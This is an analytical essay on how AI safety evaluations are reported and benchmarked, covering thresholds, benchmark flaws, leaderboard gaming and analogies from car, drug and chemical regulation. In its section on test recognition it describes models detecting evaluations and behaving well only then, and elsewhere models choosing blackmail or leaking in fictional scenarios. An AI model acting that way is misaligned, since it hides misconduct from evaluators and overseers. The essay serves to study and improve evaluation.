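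Some of the omissions limited what readers could learn. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to cause concern. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The virology comparison is unreliable because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

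Disclosure does not always give readers what they need. OpenAI stated that it had used the single-answer format for o3, but readers could not have known that another format would show a difference between o3 and o1. A developer could also meet every STREAM criterion while reporting a poor test, because McCaslin and colleagues designed the standard to assess the reporting, not the evaluation. The three reports came out before STREAM, so their scores can't show whether the standard has improved reporting.

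Developers also disagree with outsiders about how much should be public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) sorts information from biological evaluations into what developers can publish, what they should share only within trusted networks, and what they should disclose privately. The industry body puts in-depth methods and fully specified threat models in the middle tier, whereas STREAM would make much of this public by default. But secrecy doesn't explain every gap in the companies' reports. The forum's March 2025 list of information suitable for the public includes example tasks, yet all three companies published reports shortly afterwards without any example questions.

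### The same threshold

Two developers could run the same test, report it the same way and still reach opposite decisions, because each sets its own threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three companies' policies on cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much additional harm its model could cause. OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic never settled on a threshold, and dropped the category from its policy in February 2026.

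A model could therefore cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anterola and colleagues worry that companies with weak or vague thresholds will put pressure on the others to relax theirs. They propose a minimum threshold for all developers, with a shared way of measuring it, and would let any company set a stricter one. For cyberattacks, they would measure expected harm per year:

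expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at one kind of attack, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victims $1 million. The expected harm is $200 million. If a model increases the number of attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $360 million, so the model adds $160 million. Anterola and colleagues would then adjust that figure for how the developer releases the model. Restricting access to trusted customers lowers it, while publishing the model for anyone to download can raise it, because users can remove the safeguards.

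The formula makes policies comparable, but its results depend on the accuracy of its inputs. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that raised this total by 1% would add $5 billion on the central estimate, but the true figure could plausibly be between $1 billion and $10 billion. Two auditors using the same formula could therefore disagree about whether the model had crossed a $5 billion threshold. The researchers acknowledge that most of the other inputs are their own illustrative guesses.

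They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. For models that automate AI research, they based the threshold on whether AI progress has sped up beyond its usual trend, rather than on an estimate of harm.

Agreement on thresholds may still be achievable. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) write in *The Singapore Consensus* that competing developers could have a common interest in sharing carefully defined thresholds, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. Anterola and colleagues' argument that a common minimum would prevent a race to the bottom is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it yet because developers have not adopted one.

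Developers would also need to agree on which attackers they are worried about. A claim that a model gives "novices" no dangerous help means little when the Los Alamos study gave its novices three days and the Active Site study gave them eight weeks. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) suggests that developers describe the attacker before they run a test, using six attributes with several levels each: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time.

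Zhang compares specifying the attacker before testing to the analysis plans that researchers write before a randomised trial. If a developer specified an attacker with a year and a large budget, it could not then present a short test on unpaid students as evidence about that attacker. Doing this is most useful for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw them if it has underestimated the attacker.

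A shared vocabulary would not settle which attackers matter most, and a developer could still choose to test against a weak one. Zhang's proposal also does not show that different teams would interpret the levels in the same way. Researchers could check this fairly easily by giving several teams the same profile and seeing whether they chose similar participants, tools and time limits.

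## Do fixed tests narrow what gets tested?

Using the same questions each time makes results comparable, but fixed tests can only reveal problems that somebody thought to test for. Researchers have documented many things that such tests miss. But most studies of benchmarks can't show whether *requiring* fixed tests leads developers to do less testing of other kinds, because they examine tests that no law requires.

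### Risks that are easy to score

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, sorting them by whether people are aware of the risk and whether they understand how it arises. In 170 benchmarks (81%), the risk was familiar and the creators had chosen the triggers in advance, as in a test that tries a set of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). Another 33 searched for new examples of a familiar kind of risk. Five covered problems that machine-learning researchers know well but safety testers rarely consider, such as how a model copes with data unlike its training data, and only two looked for behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

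Most of the benchmarks are also simple in form. In 68% of them, the model answers only one message. In 79%, the main result is a pass rate, which counts a rude joke the same as usable instructions for a poison. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between degrees of harm, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for their dividing lines. Only 79 of the 210 benchmarks (38%) have definitions or measures explicitly based on an established framework, an outside regulation or a societal standard. A high score on one of the others may be hard to connect to any harm outside the test.

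Yu and colleagues use figures for an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, to show how much a pass rate can leave out. For each type of harmful request, they multiply the share that the model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, but requests for sexual content were about 120 times as common. By this formula, the model would comply with about nine requests for sexual content in every 1,000 queries, compared with about one request about self-harm in every 100,000. (The published table gives 1.2 per 1,000 for sexual content, which doesn't match its own inputs.) The formula measures exposure and ignores severity, so it doesn't show which problem is worse.

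The review shows that researchers build far more benchmarks for familiar risks than for unfamiliar ones. It provides weaker evidence that benchmarks for familiar risks crowd out the others. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and describe their exact counts as indicative. They also counted published benchmarks rather than hours of testing, and a benchmark is almost by definition a fixed set of tasks. A developer looking for unforeseen behaviour will probably use red-teaming that nobody publishes as a benchmark.

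A separate catalogue, *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), shows a similar pattern. Its most visible benchmarks mostly cover risks that researchers have long found tractable, while newer or more specialised tests cover several risks that matter in real use. Most of the tests are only in English. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that better attackers can't fix such a gap, because testers who work within a chosen set of harms, whether human or automated, can't find harms outside it. He reports that non-English prompts revealed harms that English benchmarks had missed in a current open-weight model (one that anyone can download).

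Fixed tests can also narrow the *conditions* of testing. Evaluators usually ask a model each question once, through an API, the interface that programmers use. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) tested the same OpenAI model through the API and through the ChatGPT website, using 401 questions from two bias and safety benchmarks. Through each, it ran every question three times with web search and three times without, which produced 4,812 answers.

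Turning on web search lowered accuracy by up to eight percentage points. Without search, the website was less accurate than the API on both benchmarks, but with search it was more accurate on one of them. In the worst condition, the model gave inconsistent answers to 21% of the questions when the researchers asked them again. The study covers one model from one company, and the gaps between website and API were only two or three points. Still, a developer that reports an API score has not tested quite the same product that most people use.

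This problem is fairly easy to solve by running the same questions under more conditions. Neglected risks are harder to deal with. Yu and colleagues want benchmark creators to state which risks they leave out, which only 34% of the benchmarks do. They also want researchers to invest more in open-ended methods. The EU's Code of Practice already requires open-ended testing, which seems the right kind of remedy.

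### Safety scores that rise with capability

Some tests labelled "safety" mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked whether safety benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, zero means there is no relationship, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to score as less safe.

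| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful, power-seeking conduct in text games | −49.9% |
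| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the average correlation between the capability benchmarks was 67.5%. A developer could therefore raise its ETHICS or TruthfulQA score just by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". A law that set a minimum ETHICS score would mostly reward capability, and the models that met that minimum would tend to be more sycophantic.

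I don't think a high correlation makes a test worthless. More capable models may repeat fewer misconceptions, which would benefit users, but the score adds little to what a developer already knows from capability tests. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open models of early 2024, and across such a wide range, capability will affect almost any score. The correlations could be much weaker among today's leading models, which are closer in capability. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

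Later work suggests that tests of models' behaviour track capability much less closely than tests of their knowledge. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models take harmful actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general ability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which covered 21 models, those that did better on knowledge tests were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety.

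Wang and colleagues also found that the scoring rule can determine whether safety appears to correlate with capability. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an AI agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. If the score weights safe and unsafe records equally, its correlation with general knowledge is 0.71. If the score counts only the safe records the model labels correctly, the correlation falls to 0.16.

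R-Judge's official score has a worse problem. It is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is the share of records that are unsafe, 52.7%. Its F1 score is therefore 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. That beats five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some extent.

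Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on three benchmarks. One of these, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task a model completes and doesn't separately reward refusal. Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly weak model, got the best safety score on AgentHarm, possibly because it wasn't competent enough to finish the tasks. On R-Judge, it correctly recognised only 4% of the safe records, the worst result of the 18. A regulator would rank these models quite differently depending on which of these two benchmarks it chose.

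Small samples make such patterns easy to misread. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between the two tests in their first seven models (correlation −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models (+0.02). They treat all their analyses as exploratory, and they ran each model only once per benchmark.

### Preparing for the test and choosing what to submit

Once a score matters, developers have reasons to prepare for that test and to submit only their best attempt. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena ranks general quality, not safety, and participation is voluntary. Its questions change constantly, which should make it harder to game than a fixed list of questions.

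In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. They found that a few companies had tested many versions of their models in private and could then publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, a competitor that had submitted its own models.

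Even if all 27 versions were equally good, luck would make one of them look better than the rest. If each score had a standard error of five points, the highest score would be about ten points too high on average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a similar estimate of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also says that this advantage fades as new users vote, and that any company could test as many versions as it wanted if the site had capacity.

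Fresh votes correct for luck, as LMArena says, but not for a developer tuning its model to please voters. In April 2025, Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). More votes would only have measured more precisely how much people liked that version.

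Singh and colleagues also tested how much preparation can raise a score. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result is not evidence about the live site. That is a fair defence of Arena, but it makes the experiment more relevant to fixed tests, because training on similar questions more than doubled the score on one.

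Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, gives a model tested anonymously only a preliminary score until enough people have voted on the public version. A company that gets an early place on the leaderboard must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. But Arena still lets companies test several versions in private and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and to limit the number of versions, suggesting a maximum of three at a time.

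Selective submission could do more lasting damage in a safety test, because new users don't keep correcting the score. Suppose a developer has ten equally safe versions of a model, each of which gives a harmful answer to 2% of prompts. It runs a 500-prompt benchmark once on each version and reports only the best result, which will be about 1.1% on average, little more than half the true rate. Retesting the chosen version on new prompts or publishing all ten results would remove the error.

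### Leaked and faulty questions

A model may have seen a test's questions during training. The test may also mark some answers wrongly, because its answer key is mistaken or its scoring software rejects correct answers. SWE-bench Verified, long a leading programming benchmark, had both problems. It asks models to fix faults in real open-source software and checks the fixes with automated tests. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) recounts OpenAI's findings that many of these tests rejected solutions that worked, and that scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark's source material during training.

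In an audit released in February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems in an AI coding benchmark and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed to solve, so the flaw rate in the rest is probably lower. Even so, a model that solved every problem correctly could have lost up to 16 percentage points because of the flawed tests.

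The two problems make each other worse. If a test accepts only one way of fixing a fault, a model that remembers the original fix will pass, while a model that works out a different but equally good fix will fail. These difficult problems decide the order at the top of the leaderboard, so the benchmark could reward memory over skill there.

The effect of a leaked safety test depends on what the test measures. A model trained on the questions in a test of dangerous knowledge may look more dangerous than it is, and its developer may add unnecessary safeguards. A model trained on the prompts in a test of refusals may learn to refuse those prompts but still answer the same requests when they are reworded, which would make it look safer than it is.

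Keeping questions private makes leaks less likely but faults harder to find, because outsiders can't check each problem as they can with a public benchmark and have to trust the owner. A sensible compromise would be to let an independent group inspect the hidden questions, or to publish each set when a new one replaces it.

Another defence is to use fresh questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, gives the example of LiveBench, which takes its questions from recent sources so that models are less likely to have seen them. But this year's questions may be easier or harder than last year's. Test makers can keep some old questions to check for this, but those are the most likely to leak.

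### Tests that stop separating models

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the highest level anyone has reached and the differences between them are too small to trust. Akhtar and colleagues measured this for 60 language benchmarks by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best model with the uncertainty in that gap:

saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

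The index is 1 if the top five models have the same score, and it approaches zero as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues treat 0.7 or more as high saturation. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9.

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the analysis, they treat each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its number of questions. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88% on a benchmark with 400 questions. They would treat it as having 20 questions, which gives an index of 0.84, or high saturation. With all 400 questions, the index would be 0.03. When they tried using the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order from most to least saturated barely changed.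 The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but this is partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. Private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones, but only four were private, far too few to conclude that hiding questions doesn't help.

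Expert-written benchmarks seemed to last longer than others of the same age, but this can change quickly. According to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% by July 2026 on the original version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, one of the two examples given.

Developers and journalists may still treat small differences on a saturated test as meaningful. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

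How much saturation matters for safety depends on what people use the test for. If regulators want a minimum standard, a test that every current model passes is still useful, because a later model could fail it. Akhtar and colleagues note that saturation may simply mean that models have mastered the task. Saturation is more of a problem in tests of dangerous capabilities. When every new model gets nearly full marks on a virology test, evaluators can no longer tell from the test whether the latest model is slightly or vastly more capable than the one before.

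Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger question sets, regular updates, hidden subsets that change over time, and rules written in advance for when to retire a benchmark. A law or formal standard that names a particular benchmark would make it difficult to retire, and developers might have to keep running the test for years after its creators had abandoned it. It would be safer for the law or standard to name a body that chooses and replaces the questions.

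### Models that recognise a test

Even new, correct and difficult questions won't help much if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise evaluations and exploit loopholes in them, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Researchers can't easily say how often models recognise tests, because the answer depends on how they measure it. They could count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it does. They could ask the model directly, but the question itself may make it suspicious. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore want any claim about evaluation awareness to state the conditions, the scoring method and the denominator of the percentage. If one developer reports a rate of 10% and another reports 30%, the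 second developer's model may not be more aware.

A simple calculation shows how much damage recognition could do. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *m* of real situations. In a test, it recognises a share *r* of the situations as artificial and always behaves well in those. If recognition has nothing to do with how tempting the situation is, then

observed misconduct = m × (1 − r)

If the true rate of misconduct is 2%, but the model recognises 80% of the tests and behaves well in those, evaluators will observe misconduct in only 0.4% of tests, or about four cases in a thousand instead of 20. Running 10,000 tests will make the estimate more precise, but it will still be about 0.4% rather than 2%.

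They could correct the result by dividing it by 1 − *r*, but they would need a good estimate of *r*. The assumption behind the formula is also doubtful, because the situations most likely to make a model misbehave, such as a fictional company with an obvious opportunity for blackmail, may also be the easiest to recognise as tests. In that case, the true rate would be higher than the corrected figure.

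Models can probably recognise fixed tests more easily than open-ended ones, because they may have seen the format or read about the tests during training. Hidden and rotating questions only partly solve this, since a new question can still look like a test question. More realistic material should help more. Yu and colleagues suggest drawing test cases from real conversations between users and chatbots, although privacy limits how far evaluators can do this. Open-ended tests can also be recognisable, because a red-teamer's requests can look as artificial as a benchmark's.

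### Would a mandate reduce other testing?

All this is good evidence that a developer relying only on fixed tests would miss important problems, but it doesn't show that a law requiring fixed tests would lead developers to test less in other ways. None of the benchmark studies described here compared what developers did before and after such a law, and most of the narrowness they found arose without one. Researchers built 170 benchmarks for familiar risks because those risks are easier to measure, and companies competed for places on Arena because customers and journalists paid attention to it.

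The argument that a mandate would displace other testing depends on developers having a fixed amount of time. Suppose a team has 20 working days before a release and would normally spend five on benchmarks and 15 on open-ended testing. If a law requires benchmarks that take 12 days and the release date doesn't move, only eight days are left for open-ended testing. But if a less careful developer might have spent only two days on testing of any kind, the same law would add at least ten days of testing and displace almost no open-ended work.

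Automated benchmarks also need little staff time once set up, so the direct loss may be small. I worry more about incentives. If regulators check only a benchmark score, a manager who has to cut costs will find the open-ended work easiest to cut. Yu and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI fairness measures, which satisfied scholars, companies, campaigners and the media but confined the debate to narrow technical terms.

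Researchers could look for direct evidence by, for example, comparing the range of tests that Chinese providers ran before and after China introduced its fixed question banks in 2024, using foreign developers as a comparison group. The result would be hard to interpret, because models improved a great deal over the same period and companies don't publish everything they test. The EU's Code would be a poor case to study, because it also requires open-ended testing. Car crash and emissions tests, which governments have required for decades, offer a much longer record of how companies respond to fixed tests.

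## What happened when other fields mandated study designs?

One crash test shows how car makers respond to a fixed test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, began crashing cars at 40 mph into a barrier that overlaps only a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side. The test simulates a front corner hitting a tree or a pole. Such crashes are dangerous because the impact misses the main structure at the front of a typical car.

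IIHS's test is not a legal requirement, but carmakers wanted good ratings. *Small overlap gap* (IIHS, 2016) reports that 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles by 2016, and that nearly three quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating on the side that IIHS tested.

### The side that IIHS did not test

IIHS then ran the same crash test on the passenger's side. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) reports the results for seven small SUVs that all had good ratings for protecting the driver. By the same standard, only one would have earned a good rating for protecting the passenger, while three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor. The 2015 Toyota RAV4 did worst. Its structure pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open.

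Some of the gap has innocent explanations. The steering wheel and pedals need supports that also brace the driver's side. In two of the SUVs, the difference between the sides was small enough to be normal variation between tests. A third SUV had almost identical structural damage on both sides and lost its good rating because a dummy's head slid between the airbags.

The other four held up much worse on the passenger's side. In two of them, engineers could see that the sides were built differently. The other two looked symmetrical, so an inspector who only looked at the cars would have missed the difference. IIHS thinks the makers of those two had probably used stronger or thicker material only on the driver's side.

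Carmakers seem to have improved the driver's side, which affected their rating, and done less for the passenger's side, but there is no evidence that passengers were less safe than before 2012. IIHS had encouraged makers to start with the driver's side if that meant improving more vehicles quickly, which was reasonable because every car on the road has a driver.

IIHS introduced a passenger-side test in 2017 and found no poor or marginal structures among the midsize cars it tested (The Truth About Cars, *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers*, 2017). The result is encouraging, but midsize cars are a different class from small SUVs, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison.

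IIHS already had a cheaper remedy in its roof-strength test. It picks which side to test at random so that makers reinforce both, as Kelsey Mays of Cars.com explains. A maker that strengthens only one side will always pass if that side is always tested, but will fail half the time if the side is chosen at random.

Having several organisations run tests can help too. IIHS ran an older test, in which the barrier overlaps 40% of the car's width, on the passenger side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, and both did well. IIHS was not surprised, because makers sell many models worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car. No other organisation ran the newer test, so makers did not have this reason to strengthen both sides.

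### Cars that recognised the test

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected the official emissions test from signs such as the movement of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

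The laboratory test was precise and repeatable, but the engine rarely ran the same way on the road, so more laboratory tests would have confirmed the wrong answer. The EU has since added on-road tests to its approval process.

AI models that recognise an evaluation could behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's cars did during emissions tests. A model might learn to do this without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software, so investigators could look for the code and the people responsible.

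### Proof that a medicine works

Medicine has the best-known design mandate. In 1962 the US began to require companies to show that a new drug was effective as well as safe. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 87-781* (1962) required evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, but its definition of this evidence doesn't mention random assignment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added detail over the following years, and randomised trials became the usual way to meet the requirement, though the FDA's rules still allow other kinds of comparison.

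Congress required proof of a drug's benefit in response to thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, mainly in Europe. The FDA had never approved thalidomide for sale in the US, and the new rule mostly addressed effectiveness rather than safety. It would not have kept out a harmful drug that worked.

But the rule did address a real problem. The law also covered drugs that the FDA had approved between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone, and about 4,000 of these were still on sale. Thirty panels of six experts reviewed the companies' evidence for about 16,000 approved uses. Only 12% of the drugs were effective for everything their makers claimed, according to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*. By 1984, the FDA had classed 2,225 of 3,443 products as effective and 1,051, or about 31%, as not effective. The rest were awaiting a decision.

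The two sets of figures are compatible, because a drug could work for one of its uses and fail for others. They show how much the old standard had let through, but not how much of the later improvement came from randomised trials in particular, since a rule requiring any decent evidence of benefit would also have removed many of these drugs.

### Trials that measured the wrong thing

A trial can meet the requirement and still measure something that matters little to patients. Heart attacks and deaths take years to accumulate, so researchers often use a surrogate outcome, such as blood pressure or cholesterol, that changes sooner. This works only if improving the surrogate also improves patients' health.

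Hormone treatment after the menopause shows how surrogate outcomes can mislead doctors. A randomised trial published in 1995 found that hormones improved blood fats and other measures linked to heart disease. In 2002, a much larger trial, the Women's Health Initiative, found that a combination of two hormones increased heart disease. *The slippery slope of surrogate outcomes* (D'Agostino, 2000) cites two other large trials whose results contradicted what doctors had expected from surrogates.

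Random assignment worked in the 1995 trial, which correctly measured the effect on blood fats. The mistake was to infer the effect on heart disease from that result. People make a similar assumption when they judge laboratory skill from a human uplift study that measures the quality of written answers.

Trials before approval also miss rare harms. If a drug causes a serious reaction in 1 patient in 10,000, trials with 3,000 patients have a 74% chance of including no case, but about 100 people will have the reaction if a million later take the drug.

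The FDA therefore keeps collecting reports of suspected side effects after approval, and it can require further studies, change a drug's warnings or seek its withdrawal. These reports have no control arm and miss many side effects, but they cover more people, and a wider variety of people, than trials do. Regulators can more easily accept a trial's limits when they have a second source of evidence and can act on it.

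### Announcing the outcome in advance

A 1997 US law changed medical research without prescribing a study design. It created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers record a trial's purpose, design and main outcome. Registration is meant to stop them from measuring many things and presenting whichever result looks best.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

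Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on another measure of heart health. If the researchers had been free to make that measure the main outcome, up to 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have reported success, almost the same share as before 2000.

The drop fits the idea that registration stopped researchers from choosing flattering outcomes, but doesn't prove it. Registration coincides exactly with publication date, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot claim registration was the cause.

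One possible alternative is that later trials measured harder outcomes. Many of the early trials used surrogates, while most of the later ones counted deaths, heart attacks and other medical events. Kaplan and Irvin list each trial's main outcome, which makes a rough check possible:

| Main outcome | Trials finding a benefit, before 2000 | Trials finding a benefit, 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, heart attacks and other medical events | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
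| Surrogates, such as blood pressure or artery width | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |
| All trials | 17 of 30 | 2 of 25 |

The change in outcomes explains very little of the fall in the overall success rate. If each kind of trial had kept its earlier rate, the overall rate would have fallen only from 57% to about 52%.

Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for new treatments to help. The Institute had also become more closely involved in running its trials. And 12 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the 1997 law, so their researchers could not have used the registry when they first planned the work. Registration could still have discouraged them from switching outcomes at the end, but it probably wasn't the only thing that did.

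Broader studies have found smaller differences. In *Association between trial registration and positive study findings*, Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues (2017) examined 1,122 trials published in a single month across all fields of medicine. Positive results appeared in 52.1% of registered trials and 60.9% of unregistered ones. After adjusting for funding, size and other features, they estimated that registered trials were 13% less likely to report a positive result (95% interval 2% to 22%). They call this "little evidence of a difference".

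Their method may understate what registration could achieve. They counted a trial as positive if it succeeded on the main outcome named in the published article, even if the researchers had registered a different one. Most registrations also came after the trial had begun. But trials registered on time showed almost the same reduction as those registered late, which is evidence against a large effect from early registration.

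Leading medical journals announced that they would not publish trials starting from July 2005 unless the researchers registered them before enrolling patients. In *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) found that only 52% of the trials in their sample that started after that date complied, and 17% were never registered. They also compared trials of similar treatments. Treatments tended to look more effective in trials that had not been registered in advance, but the difference could have been due to chance.

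Very large trials often find no benefit anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 of them, and only 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Registration probably makes exaggerated claims less common, but the fall from 57% to 8% is a poor estimate of its effect.

The pre-registration rule did little to limit what researchers could study, because they can register any outcome and any design. But a single main outcome can still hide useful differences between patients. The Incidental Economist's *Pre-registration of clinical trials is associated with fewer positive findings*, a commentary that welcomes the rule, says some heart drugs may work well for people with certain genes and fail for others, which an average would not show.

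### Good records and insensitive tests

In the 1970s, US investigators looked into fraud in chemical testing at Industrial Bio-Test, one of the country's largest private testing laboratories. The EPA told 235 chemical companies to re-examine more than 4,000 of the laboratory's tests, and the scandal raised doubts about 15% of the pesticides approved in the US. Three of the laboratory's staff were convicted in 1983 of doctoring data.

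The FDA responded in 1978 with rules called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), and the EPA adopted similar ones in 1983. They cover animal care, equipment calibration, written protocols and the storage of raw data. An inspector can then trace a figure in a report to the original record, which makes fraud harder.

Separate official guidelines, not GLP itself, prescribe the study design, for instance by setting out which effects a study should look for. But when regulators give priority to studies that follow both, the combination works much like a design mandate.

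US and European regulators applied this preference to bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in some plastics and in the linings of food cans. BPA can act like the hormone oestrogen. The regulators judged it safe at the levels people were exposed to, relying mainly on a few industry-funded studies that followed GLP. They gave much less weight to hundreds of academic studies, many of which reported harm at low doses. *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies* reports that nearly 1,000 studies were left unused, and that other expert panels reached different conclusions from essentially the same literature.

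Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008), in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, argue that the preferred studies could not have detected the harm. Their best evidence concerns positive controls, which are substances already known to have an effect that researchers include to check that an experiment can detect one. In two of the industry studies, the positive control was a powerful synthetic oestrogen, and it had no effect on any outcome. That suggests the experiments had failed, and a US government panel refused to use either study. Another study used a strain of rat that responds to synthetic oestrogen only at doses more than 100 times those in contraceptive pills, relative to body weight.

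Like a trial with too few participants, an experiment on an animal that is insensitive to the chemical will probably find nothing whether or not the chemical is harmful, and good records don't correct this. Myers and colleagues also list effects that the GLP studies had never examined, including changes in metabolism and early signs of prostate and breast cancer.

Rochelle Tyl, who directed some of the criticised studies, replied in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009) that her critics had ignored the difference between exploratory research and studies done to a guideline. Academic laboratories look for new effects, and some of what they find will turn out to be chance or of no importance to health. Regulators need methods that different laboratories can repeat, with outcomes that scientists have agreed how to interpret. This is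 a good reason to be cautious about a new finding, but a weak reason to set aside hundreds of them.

The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. In *Good Laboratory Practices* (2009), Myers and colleagues accept the rules' original purpose of making fraud less likely, but object to using the rules to decide which studies count as evidence.

The critics' evidence also has a weakness. *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices* (vom Saal and Myers, 2010) contrasts more than 200 government-funded studies that found effects at low doses with industry-funded studies, none of which found any. But the two groups differed in their methods as well as their funding, so the contrast can't show which mattered more. Academic journals may also have been more likely to publish studies that found an effect.

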